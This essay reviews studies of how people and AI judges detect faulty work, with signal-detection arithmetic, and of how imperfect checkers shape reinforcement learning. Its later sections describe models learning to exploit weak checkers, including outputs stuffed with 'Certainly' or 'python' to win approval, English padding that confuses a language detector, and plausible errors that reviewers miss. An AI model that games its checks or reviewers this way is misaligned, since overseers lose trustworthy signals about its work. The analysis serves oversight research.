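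Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If inspectors find 12 of 20 planted faults and 9 real ones, the program probably started with about 15 real faults, so about 6 remain. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If experimenters plant mostly obvious mistakes, the estimate will be too low.

### Starting with ordinary use

Testers have good reason to test ordinary use first. Most people who fill in the form will be between 19 and 65, so a fault that affects them will do the most damage. If the program can't accept an age of 30, there is little point in testing how it handles the word "forty". Calikli and Bener cite the psychologist Fenna Poletiek, who recommends starting with mild tests and gradually making them more severe. On this view, testers can use early positive tests to learn where to look harder.

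The argument justifies starting with ordinary cases, but a tester who stops there will miss the unusual ones. Students in the Oulu experiment may have been stopping there rather than leaving the unusual cases until later. If they had only been postponing them, the group with twice as much time should have written many more inconsistent tests. That group wrote 23 more tests than the other, but 21 of those were consistent, and six of its 21 students finished early. More time seems to have produced mainly more confirmation, although the students were inexperienced testers working with an unfamiliar application.

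Dijkstra's example of a multiplier circuit suggests another reason to test beyond ordinary use. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones. Testers can only guess what ordinary use will be, and in security that guess can be poor because attackers look for inputs the programmers never tried.

### Test counts and discrimination

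These experiments are good evidence about how testers choose checks, but they don't show that testers are bad at recognizing faults. A student who never thinks of typing "forty" may still be able to recognize a crash. A tester has to choose an input, notice whether the result is wrong, and decide whether the problem is serious enough to reject the program. The Oulu students only designed tests and never saw a result. In the bowling experiments, the computer compared each result with the expected one, so participants didn't have to notice failures themselves.

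Counts of tests cannot provide a d′ or a criterion, which require verdicts on both faulty and correct work. Even if the students had given verdicts on the 14 bowling programs, a false rejection rate could not have been calculated, because every program failed some of the tests. An experimenter could fix this by giving testers a mix of faulty and thoroughly checked programs, letting them choose their own tests, and asking them to approve or reject each program. Recording the tests as well as the verdicts would show how often testers approved a program after seeing it fail, and how often they never ran a test that could have made it fail.

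## How people and AI judges evaluate AI output

Some recent studies of AI output record verdicts on both faulty and correct work, which most experiments on software testing do not. Their results can therefore be used to calculate both d′, which measures how well reviewers tell faulty work from correct work, and c, which measures how much they lean toward approval.

### Planted errors in an AI's ratings

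EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 videos on ten qualities, first on their own and then with the system's scores and reasons. The researchers told them that the system could be wrong, but not that some scores were deliberately wrong by two to four points. The analysis covers 26 planted errors that an expert could have checked from the video and 80 genuine scores that were within a point of the reference score.

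The experts rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or a 2 as a rejection. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. If they had set their threshold at the midpoint (c = 0), they would have caught about 71% of the errors but rejected about 29% of the correct scores.

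The experts did not necessarily trust the system too much. About a quarter of the scores in the analysis were planted errors. At that rate, the most accurate threshold is about 1.0 for a reviewer with this d′ who considers a missed error and a false dispute equally bad. The experts disputed scores slightly more readily than that, although nobody had told them how many errors to expect. Their threshold would be ideal if a missed error were about 1.4 times as bad as a false dispute.

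Poor discrimination accounts for more of the misses. Discrimination was poor partly because teaching quality is to some extent a matter of taste, and the experts agreed only moderately when they scored the videos alone. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But a four-point error puts a score at the wrong end of the scale. Differences in taste can hardly explain why the experts missed 45% of those, so some of them may not have looked closely.

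Spotting an error seldom led the experts to change their own scores. They revised 21% of their scores where the system's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that detection does not imply revision, but these experts had already scored each video themselves, so ignoring a bad AI score was usually the sensible response. The result would be more worrying if the AI's score stood by default, as it does in many offices.

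### When the machine is usually right

*Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024) describes two kinds of mistake that this bias can cause. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong advice, and an *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine raised no warning, such as a bug that an AI code checker didn't flag.

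People who already have an opinion may respond differently. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates to help. The experts ended up closer to the AI's estimate when it resembled their earlier mistake, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. Some of this could happen even if the experts ignored the AI, because a person who repeats an old estimate will land near any advice that resembles it. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI overall but weakened the link with their earlier mistakes.

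In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew an AI model was usually but not always right. ("Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors.) In two experiments, participants answered two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few knew much about these subjects. The model's answers were right 75% of the time.

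In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed each one with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, before giving a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%.

The model got one of each participant's questions wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered that question correctly, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. These rates give a d′ and a c of about 0.6 each, so the participants were worse than the EduPanel experts at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

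Even this catch rate overstates how well participants detected errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot argued for the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. In another 40, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself, or pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues doubt that such questioning would expose a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other.

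Participants would have scored higher by trusting the model more. With a quarter of the answers wrong and a d′ of 0.6, the most accurate threshold is about 1.8, at which a reviewer accepts roughly 94% of the wrong answers. Such a reviewer's judgments would provide almost no information about when the model is wrong.

Half the participants had first read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer. They moved less toward the model's answer than the other participants did, and they were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but they had not improved measurably more from where they started. An experiment of this size could easily miss an overall benefit, because when only a quarter of the answers are wrong, catching 12 percentage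 points more of them raises total accuracy by three points.

### Research that adds confidence

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

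The lists did not help. People who had them got 73% of the questions right, and people without them got 74%. Ten other participants, who did only their own research and saw no AI answers, also got 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Someone who believed GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%.

After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was true even of the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did learn something from the research. In a shorter version of the paper, published in 2026, one participant reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

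A search that finds no contradiction is good evidence only if it would probably have found one if there was one. Many of these searches were unlikely to find one. Legal, medical and other experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. This is plausible, because evidence that separates right answers from wrong ones should, on average, lower a careful person's confidence in the wrong ones. But GPT-4 got only 12 of the questions wrong, perhaps because the sources people find most easily on those questions are misleading, and those sources could also mislead someone with no prior belief. Researchers could help settle this by having a larger group of people research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, then comparing how their confidence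 changed on those 12.

The shorter version also re-examines an influential 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. Participants did best when they didn't consult the chatbot at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. Hard questions may also take longer to discuss. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the advantage came from knowledge the chatbot lacked, and it will shrink as models learn more.

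### Critiques written by AI

AI can also help reviewers by pointing out possible faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticize code that ChatGPT had written. It found more bugs than human reviewers did, but it also invented more. People who used it as an assistant invented fewer bugs than the model did alone.

A critic can always find more real faults by lowering its threshold and listing everything that looks slightly odd, but it will then also report more faults that don't exist. It improves on the reviewer's ability to tell real faults from false ones only if it detects things that the reviewer can't see or wouldn't look for.

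EduPanel sometimes noticed mistakes that human experts had missed. In a video about cell division, the narrator said that DNA replicates during a stage called Prophase I, when it replicates earlier. The system noticed this mistake, which all 12 experts had missed. Dong and colleagues found at most 16 cases in which the system seemed to notice something the experts as a group had overlooked. After the experts read its comments, the average error in their scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points.

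That improvement is probably overstated. The researcher who set the reference scores had read the system's comments too. When Dong and colleagues used the experts' own earlier scores as the reference instead, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group scored the videos a second time without the AI, so some of the gain may come from practice.

AI critics can also run checks that people skip. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that AI reviewers had opened the papers' code and found problems in it, and one said a human reviewer would not have done so. These individual remarks don't establish how often the AI reviewers were right.

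Readers have trouble checking a critique when the critic has examined more of the work than they have. One of the scientists verified an AI's criticism by asking Claude Code, another AI system. Another thought a criticism seemed correct but hadn't read all the code, so he or she couldn't rule out that the check reported missing was elsewhere in it. A reader who trusts critiques without checking them will make a false rejection when the critic invents a problem and an omission error when the critic overlooks one.

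An AI critic's catch rate also depends heavily on the kind of fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of five short programs. Some were bugs only by the conventions of a particular industry, such as an aircraft maintenance rule that required both a number of flight hours and a number of flights when either should have been enough. The catch rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge spotting the bug required. Code that implements the wrong maintenance rule can look sensible to a reviewer who has never seen the right one. Because every program contained a bug, the results can't be used to calculate a false rejection rate or d′.

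### AI reviewers of AI-written code

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* by Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) reports both rates for recent models. AI programming agents had written 90 patches (proposed code changes) to fix reported problems in Django, a popular tool for building websites. All 90 passed the standard tests of a widely used benchmark. After applying stricter tests and rechecking the labels, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

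Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high "effort", a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the project's code and run their own tests, but had no internet access and could not see the tests used for labeling.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
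| Opus | Low | 33% | 6% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Opus | Medium | 53% | 6% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Opus | High | 55% | 6% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Sonnet | Low | 35% | 6% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Sonnet | Medium | 40% | 9% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Sonnet | High | 51% | 9% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Haiku | Low | 22% | 6% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Haiku | Medium | 36% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Haiku | High | 49% | 11% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

All nine combinations lean toward approval. Opus, the largest of the three models, made 11 more catches at medium effort than at low and no more false rejections, so its discrimination improved. Haiku, the smallest, made eight more catches at medium effort than at low, but also five more false rejections. It had mostly become stricter, and it discriminated better only at high effort. Small differences in the table mean little, because one extra false rejection among the 35 correct patches can change d′ by about 0.2.

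At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, much as people click through permission requests. However, it was not approving at random. A third of those patches were wrong, compared with 61% of the whole set, so Opus seems to have skipped the reasoning mainly on patches that looked simple.

The labels are the weakest part of the experiment. The stricter tests are based on the project's official fix and may check for behavior that the original problem report didn't require. When the researchers later asked Opus itself about this, it judged that the report clearly required the tested behavior for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches and did not require it for 32. Some of the "false acceptances" may therefore be reasonable approvals. The reviewers caught wrong patches at the highest rate when the report clearly required the tested behavior.

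Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes during training. When its reasoning relied on a memorized fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. Resemblance to a familiar fix may have made a wrong patch seem safer than it was, but the patches in those cases may also have been harder to judge.

Even an imperfect reviewer helps somewhat. About 17% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark fail the stricter tests. If Opus screened the passing patches at high effort, 91% of those it accepted would be correct, up from 83% with no reviewer.

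Shen and colleagues did not ask programmers to review the same patches, so we can't tell from their results whether people would do better. The students in Wen and colleagues' study judged AI-written programs after running a few simple tests, and had fewer ways to check them than these models did.

### Agreeable judges and how they vote

Jain and colleagues tested 14 AI judges on feedback about student programs. Most of the judges recognized valid feedback far more reliably than invalid feedback, a tendency the researchers call *agreeableness bias*. A typical judge recognizes 96% of the valid feedback and 25% of the invalid, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.1 and a c of 1.2.

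Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any judge, but recognized only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the least of any. Its d′ is again 1.1, with a c of 0.4, so it was more willing to reject feedback but no better at telling valid from invalid. The name "agreeableness bias" is therefore only partly accurate for this group, because a less agreeable judge with the same d′ just makes different mistakes.

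A developer can combine several judges by letting them vote. Under a majority vote, the 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid feedback, because most of them approved most of it. Jain and colleagues instead propose a *minority veto*, in which a few votes against an item are enough to reject it. A threshold of four votes worked best, catching 31% of the invalid feedback and approving 95.5% of the valid feedback, for a d′ of 1.2 and a c of 1.1.

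The 14 judges together were thus hardly better than one at telling valid feedback from invalid. If judges who each caught 25% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4% of the valid feedback made their mistakes independently, a four-vote veto would catch about 48% of the invalid feedback and wrongly reject only 0.2% of the valid. The real panel wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. The judges evidently made many of the same mistakes, and all 14 approved more than a quarter of the invalid feedback, which no voting rule could therefore have caught.

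The veto does better at the job Jain and colleagues designed it for, which is estimating what share of a model's feedback is valid. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, the veto would approve

(0.925 × 95.5%) + (0.075 × 69%) = 93.5%

of all items, only one percentage point more than the 92.5% that are really valid. The estimate is accurate because the false rejections nearly cancel out the false acceptances. For the six models whose feedback people had labeled, the veto's largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. But it still approves more than two-thirds of the invalid items, so a teacher who used it to filter out bad feedback would be disappointed.

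A statistical correction can improve the estimate further. If a judge approves 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones, and it approves 94.5% of a new model's output, then

share valid = (94.5% − 75%) / (96% − 75%) = 93%

Nobody knows the judges' two rates exactly, so Jain and colleagues estimated them for all 14 judges at once, along with the quality of the 14 models that wrote the feedback. They fitted these 42 unknowns to 196 observed approval rates, one for each pairing of a judge with a writer. They also penalized solutions that disagreed with the human labels, most heavily for errors in the judges' catch rates.

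The correction needed human labels to work well. Without any, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points, because approval rates alone don't reliably separate the judges' leniency from the quality of the work. With labels for one model, the correction matched the veto, and with labels for five, the largest error fell to 1.2 points. Labeling the feedback of five models took people about 200 hours.

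The correction assumes each judge's catch rate is the same whichever model wrote the feedback. Suppose a new model makes subtler mistakes, and the judge approves 90% of its invalid feedback instead of 75%. If 80% of the new model's feedback is valid, the judge will approve 94.8% of all its feedback, and the formula will give a validity rate of about 94%. More capable models may well make subtler mistakes, so developers would need to keep labeling new samples. Even an accurate estimate doesn't identify which items are wrong.

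### AI judges that reject good work

In other settings, AI judges instead lean toward rejection. Chen and colleagues had five language models check whether recommendations met a customer's requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. In half of the cases, the recommended restaurant failed one requirement, and a review on screen revealed this. The judges caught more than 99% of these errors but also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations, which gives a c of about −0.9.

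The researchers then added an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. The judges caught just as many errors as before, although many people worry that such an account will lead judges to approve mistakes. But they rejected more of the good recommendations, up to 60% when the account was detailed. Discrimination did not fall, and c moved to about −1.6.

The judges' explanations suggest why. In the basic version, about 60% of the false rejections cited the fact that the reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about. Labeling each review with its restaurant made false rejections much rarer, but for three of the five models they still increased with the length of the account. These models often rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed that the restaurant met one of the requirements, and a longer list of claimed checks gave them more claims to find unproven.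 The accounts had little effect on two Claude models.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why these judges were so much stricter than those of Jain and colleagues. Chen and colleagues told their judges that they were independent quality controllers and that the assistant was sometimes wrong. The judges also only had to notice a plain conflict between a requirement and a review, whereas judging feedback on a program means working out what the student was trying to do. The experiments also tested different models. There is too little evidence to say which difference matters most, but AI judges clearly have no fixed tendency to approve.

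### False flags at MagicSchool

MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools and uses AI judges to check its products' answers for problems such as false claims, excessive praise or a failure to respond to a child in distress. Human analysts read what the judges flag. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, by Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), reports that false alarms came to dominate the analysts' work. Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations, and a second AI judge disagreed with 94% of the flags.

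The judges' thresholds were also unstable. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The answers had not gotten worse, but analysts had to spend time confirming this.

The company used a benchmark of 2,482 invented conversations to measure and reduce the problem. Its 21 judges, each looking for a different kind of failure, originally raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were justified. After the changes, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were justified. False flags fell by 99%, from 3,978 to 45.

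One change was a panel rule opposite to the minority veto. The same AI model judges an answer up to five times, and the answer fails only if every verdict is a fail. The panel stops at the first pass, so most answers need just one verdict. Answers with split verdicts go on a separate, lower-priority list.

The panels were probably not the main reason for the improvement. In an early trial on three judges, requiring three unanimous fail verdicts instead of one cut flags by about 40%. A model evidently repeats many of its wrong flags when asked again, so repeating the question removes only its less consistent mistakes. Five of the 21 judges ended up without a panel, and the flag rate of one of them still fell from 11% to zero. MagicSchool also chose a different AI model for some judges and rewrote most of their instructions, and Rohlfs and colleagues think the new instructions contributed most.

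The new instructions mostly raised the criterion for failing an answer. The old instructions on excessive praise told the judge to fail an answer with three phrases of strong praise close together, which penalized warm but useful feedback. The new ones require at least five such phrases, and the praise must also be unmistakably excessive and crowd out the teaching.

The number of justified flags rose from 24 to 43, although stricter conditions for a flag would normally lead to more missed violations. If the company's count is right, the old judges missed at least 19 real failures while raising nearly 4,000 false flags, and the new judges are better at telling real failures from correct behavior. However, the staff used partly automatic rules to assess the old flags and checked all the new flags by hand. They also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 conversations, so the improvement may be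 smaller on other conversations.

Nobody knows how many violations the new judges miss, because nobody labeled the conversations that no judge flagged. The company also wrote 570 conversations with blatant failures, and the new judges caught all of them. But it had discarded any blatant case on which its staff and the AI judges disagreed, and it required the most safety-critical judges to catch every case before using them. The perfect score is therefore reassuring about extreme failures but provides little evidence about moderate ones. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the trade-off acceptable because a separate system alerts teachers to concerning messages in real time, and they advise against using their panel rule for such alerts.

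The right voting rule depends on the base rate of failures. MagicSchool's benchmark runs 21 judges on 2,482 conversations, for a total of 52,122 checks. The new judges found 43 real failures, or fewer than one per 1,000 checks. In Jain and colleagues' data, about one item in 13 was invalid. A rule that required all 14 of their judges to agree before rejecting an item would have caught 2% of the invalid feedback.

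If the minority veto had the same error rates at MagicSchool and the 43 failures were the only ones, it would catch about 13 of them and raise more than 2,300 false flags. Analysts would have to read about 180 flags for each real failure they found.

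## What approve-or-reject errors teach a model

A company that uses verdicts to filter an AI system's outputs wants to know how many violations get through. Training on verdicts instead requires that correct outputs receive more reward, on average, than violating ones. This can hold even when a reviewer misses most violations. However, a model can learn to produce the violations a reviewer misses, even if the reviewer's catch rate is fairly good.

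### The gap in average reward

Suppose an approval is worth a reward of 1 and a rejection 0. The average reward of correct outputs is then their approval rate, and the same goes for violating outputs. The difference between the two is called Youden's index:

J = approval rate of correct items − approval rate of violating items

This also equals the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. J is 1 for a flawless reviewer, 0 for one who ignores the work, and negative for one who approves violations more readily than correct work. The imaginary reviewer of 1,000 outputs, who approves 95% of correct outputs and 60% of violating ones, has a J of 0.35.

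Many training procedures compare each reward with an average. This reviewer's average reward is 0.915, so a correct output earns 0.035 more than average and a violating one earns 0.315 less. If *p* is the share of outputs that contain a violation, correct outputs earn *p* × J more than average and violating ones earn (1 − *p*) × J less. Doubling J therefore doubles how strongly training favors correct outputs over violating ones.

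In the model with two equal bell curves, J is positive at any threshold as long as d′ is positive. The imaginary reviewer, with a d′ of 1.39, has a J of 0.35 but would have a J of 0.51 at the midpoint threshold. A lean toward approval therefore weakens the training signal against violations, but can't by itself make training favor them.

### The share of violating outputs

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how fast a model learns from a faulty checker. It studies GRPO, a common training method in which a model writes several answers to a problem and an automatic checker, such as a set of unit tests, scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with positive results more likely.

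They assumed that the checker's errors are random. Every violating answer has the same chance of approval, and every correct answer has the same chance of rejection. In the simplest case,

rate of change of *p* = −η × (J / σ) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]²

The first term, η, is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. The second, J, is the only term that can be negative. The standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is in the denominator because GRPO divides by it. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) appears twice, once because the method learns by comparing correct answers with violating ones and needs some of each, and again because a given adjustment to the model changes a probability near 0 or 1 less than a probability near one half.

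The sign of J therefore determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, the share of violating answers shrinks toward zero. If J is zero, the share does not change, and if J is negative, it grows until violations dominate. Rad and colleagues describe the positive case as "rate, not fate" because random errors slow the model's learning without changing where it ends up. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.

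The word "roughly" is needed because σ also depends on the checker's errors. According to the equation, the imaginary reviewer would teach a model at 42% of a perfect reviewer's speed when half the answers contain violations, 38% when a tenth do, and 15% when one in 100 does. At that last rate, more than 90% of the reviewer's rejections are mistakes. Leniency toward violations and a few false rejections of good work therefore slow training most near the end, when the remaining violations are rare.

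The equation also implies that a perfect checker can't help with a problem the model never solves. If *p* is exactly 1, there are no correct answers to reinforce.

### Random errors in a coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and the researchers randomly changed some of the unit tests' verdicts. They trained the model five times for each combination of error rates and then tested it on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of these problems on the first attempt.

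| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The model still improved when trained with a checker that approved 70% of wrong programs, but training with one only slightly worse than chance ruined it. The training software may have caused part of that damage, because it also gave a reward of 0 to answers that ran too long, which could have pushed J further below zero.

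The experiment is weaker evidence that noisy training eventually catches up, because it stopped after two passes through the problems with the noisy runs still behind. The researchers say they can't tell where the curves would have ended.

They also switched off a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the penalty on, their theory predicts that the model settles at a point that depends on J. Leniency would then lower the model's final quality as well as slow its training, and more training wouldn't close the gap. In the textbook version of such a penalty, training with a perfect reviewer multiplies the odds of a correct output by some factor, and training with an imperfect one multiplies them by that factor raised to the power J. If a perfect reviewer would reduce violations from 10% to 0.1%, the reviewer with a J of 0.35 would reduce them only to about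 2%.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports widely varying results for random errors. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72% on a set of math problems when the checker reversed its verdicts on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when it made no errors. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another set of experiments, which used a penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending heavily on the model. Part of that loss may come from an unusual training setting.

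There is an apparent exception at J = 0, where completely random rewards raised one Qwen math model's score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. The training method may have amplified a useful habit the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Other model families gained little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on newer problems. The result is more a reason to distrust improvements on old benchmarks than to train on random rewards.

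### Is one random error worse than the other?

Rad and colleagues' table includes two checkers with a J of 0.3, and the model learned more from the one that made only false rejections. They conclude that false acceptances are especially dangerous. Their equation suggests a narrower conclusion, because the two checkers have different values of σ.

When a model fails most of the time, a checker that makes only false rejections gives few approvals, and all of them are correct. GRPO gives rare verdicts more weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when one verdict is rare. For a problem the model solves 13% of the time, the equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast with this checker as with one that makes only false acceptances. For a problem it solves 87% of the time, the advantage reverses, because rejections are then the rare verdicts, and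 a checker that makes only false acceptances never rejects correct work. When most of its work is good, a model may therefore learn faster from a lenient reviewer than from an equally informative strict one, provided the errors are random.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested 25 combinations of false acceptance and false rejection rates, each from 5% to 50%. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and measured the share of unit tests its programs passed on 90 others. Its best score was 0.878 with 50% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. But when the rates were 50% and 15%, the model did better with more false acceptances, scoring 0.886, than with more false rejections, scoring 0.860.

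Plesner and colleagues do not infer a general preference for one type of error over the other from these numbers. They ran nearly every combination only once, and their method of adding errors could not have revealed a preference anyway. For each problem, one random draw decided whether to turn all the model's passes into failures, and a second decided whether to turn all its failures into passes. If only one of these changes happens, every attempt receives the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. If both happen, the failed attempts receive the higher reward.

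If the false rejection rate is *a* and the false acceptance rate is *b*, the comparison is preserved with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) and reversed with probability *ab*. Swapping *a* and *b* changes neither probability, so the differences between swapped pairs are probably due to chance. The first probability minus the second is 1 − *a* − *b*, which is J again.

In the main experiment, a single draw determined whether all the verdicts on a problem were reversed. Reversing 20% of problems lowered performance by less than one percentage point late in training, though the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three. At 40%, the model's best score was about 8 points lower, and at 50% about 30 points lower. Errors seemed to do more damage when they affected attempts individually. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing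 all the verdicts on 10% of problems lowered it only to 0.891. Individual errors can make a bad program outrank a good one on many more problems, whereas reversing whole problems leaves most comparisons intact.

### Violations that look right

Reviewers miss some kinds of violation much more often than others, and a model can learn to produce the kinds they miss.

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, a quarter are obviously wrong, and a quarter are plausibly wrong. Reviewers approve 95% of the correct outputs, 20% of the obvious errors, and 98% of the plausible ones. They might approve plausible errors slightly more often than correct work because the errors leave out the awkward qualifications that the truth requires. Overall, reviewers approve 59% of the wrong outputs, so J is 0.95 − 0.59 = 0.36.

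In each round of training, the developer collects a large batch of outputs, discards the rejected ones, and trains the next version to produce the three kinds in the proportions that remain. After *n* rounds, the share of each kind is proportional to

starting share × (approval rate)^*n*

| Rounds | Correct | Obviously wrong | Plausibly wrong | Approval rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 77% | 0.36 |
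| 1 | 62% | 6% | 32% | 91% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 64% | 0.3% | 35% | 96% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 59% | 0% | 41% | 96% | −0.03 |
| 50 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 97% | −0.03 |

Correct outputs rise to about 64% after three rounds, then fall to about 30% after 50, even though the reviewers' standards never change. The J of 0.36 was an average of 0.75 for obvious errors and −0.03 for plausible ones. Training soon removes the obvious errors and leaves only the plausible ones, which the reviewers judge slightly worse than chance. The approval rate keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the model was still improving.

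A difference of a few percentage points in how often reviewers approve plausible errors changes the long-run result. If reviewers approved 95% of the plausible errors, the same rate as for correct outputs, the correct share would settle at two-thirds. If they approved 92%, the correct share would reach 91% after 50 rounds and keep rising. Learning succeeds in the long run only if J is positive for each kind of violation the model can produce, not just on average.

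Stricter reviewing won't necessarily help. If reviewers approve 98% of plausible errors and 95% of correct work, d′ for those errors is −0.41, meaning they look less suspicious than correct work. Under the equal-width model, reviewers strict enough to approve only half the correct outputs would still approve about 66% of the plausible errors, and the errors would come to dominate the model's outputs faster. Reviewers need a check that distinguishes plausible errors from correct work, such as looking up the facts.

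Many of reviewers' mistakes fall between these cases. The student programmers' simple tests, for example, have a J of zero for programs that fail only on large numbers, so training on them will neither remove the fault nor favor it over correct code. Training on reviewers' verdicts could, however, favor an invented court citation over an honest admission that no suitable case exists.

The example assumes that reviewers judge outputs one at a time and that their approval rates stay fixed as the model changes. It also leaves out any penalty for moving away from the original model, which would help here by stopping the process early. And a real model doesn't have a fixed stock of correct answers to draw on, so a reviewer's weakness may be easier for it to learn than the task.

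### Faults planted in a checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn from different kinds of error. They call errors *random* if the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if it depends on some other feature of the problem or answer, such as a keyword.

They trained two language models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, so a computer could always calculate the right answer. They then planted one fault at a time in the checker. The table shows how many of 500 new problems each model solved after training, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

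| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
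| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%. The two rows for random errors again show no consistent ranking. False acceptances hurt Qwen more, and false rejections hurt OLMo more.

Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and went on to learn arithmetic, while OLMo filled its answers with repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models recovered, but they picked up unwanted habits. In one result in the table, OLMo finished nine points below its clean score, so "delay" understates the effect there. A checker that rejected everything in some subject area would give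 a model nothing to learn from in that area, however long it trained.

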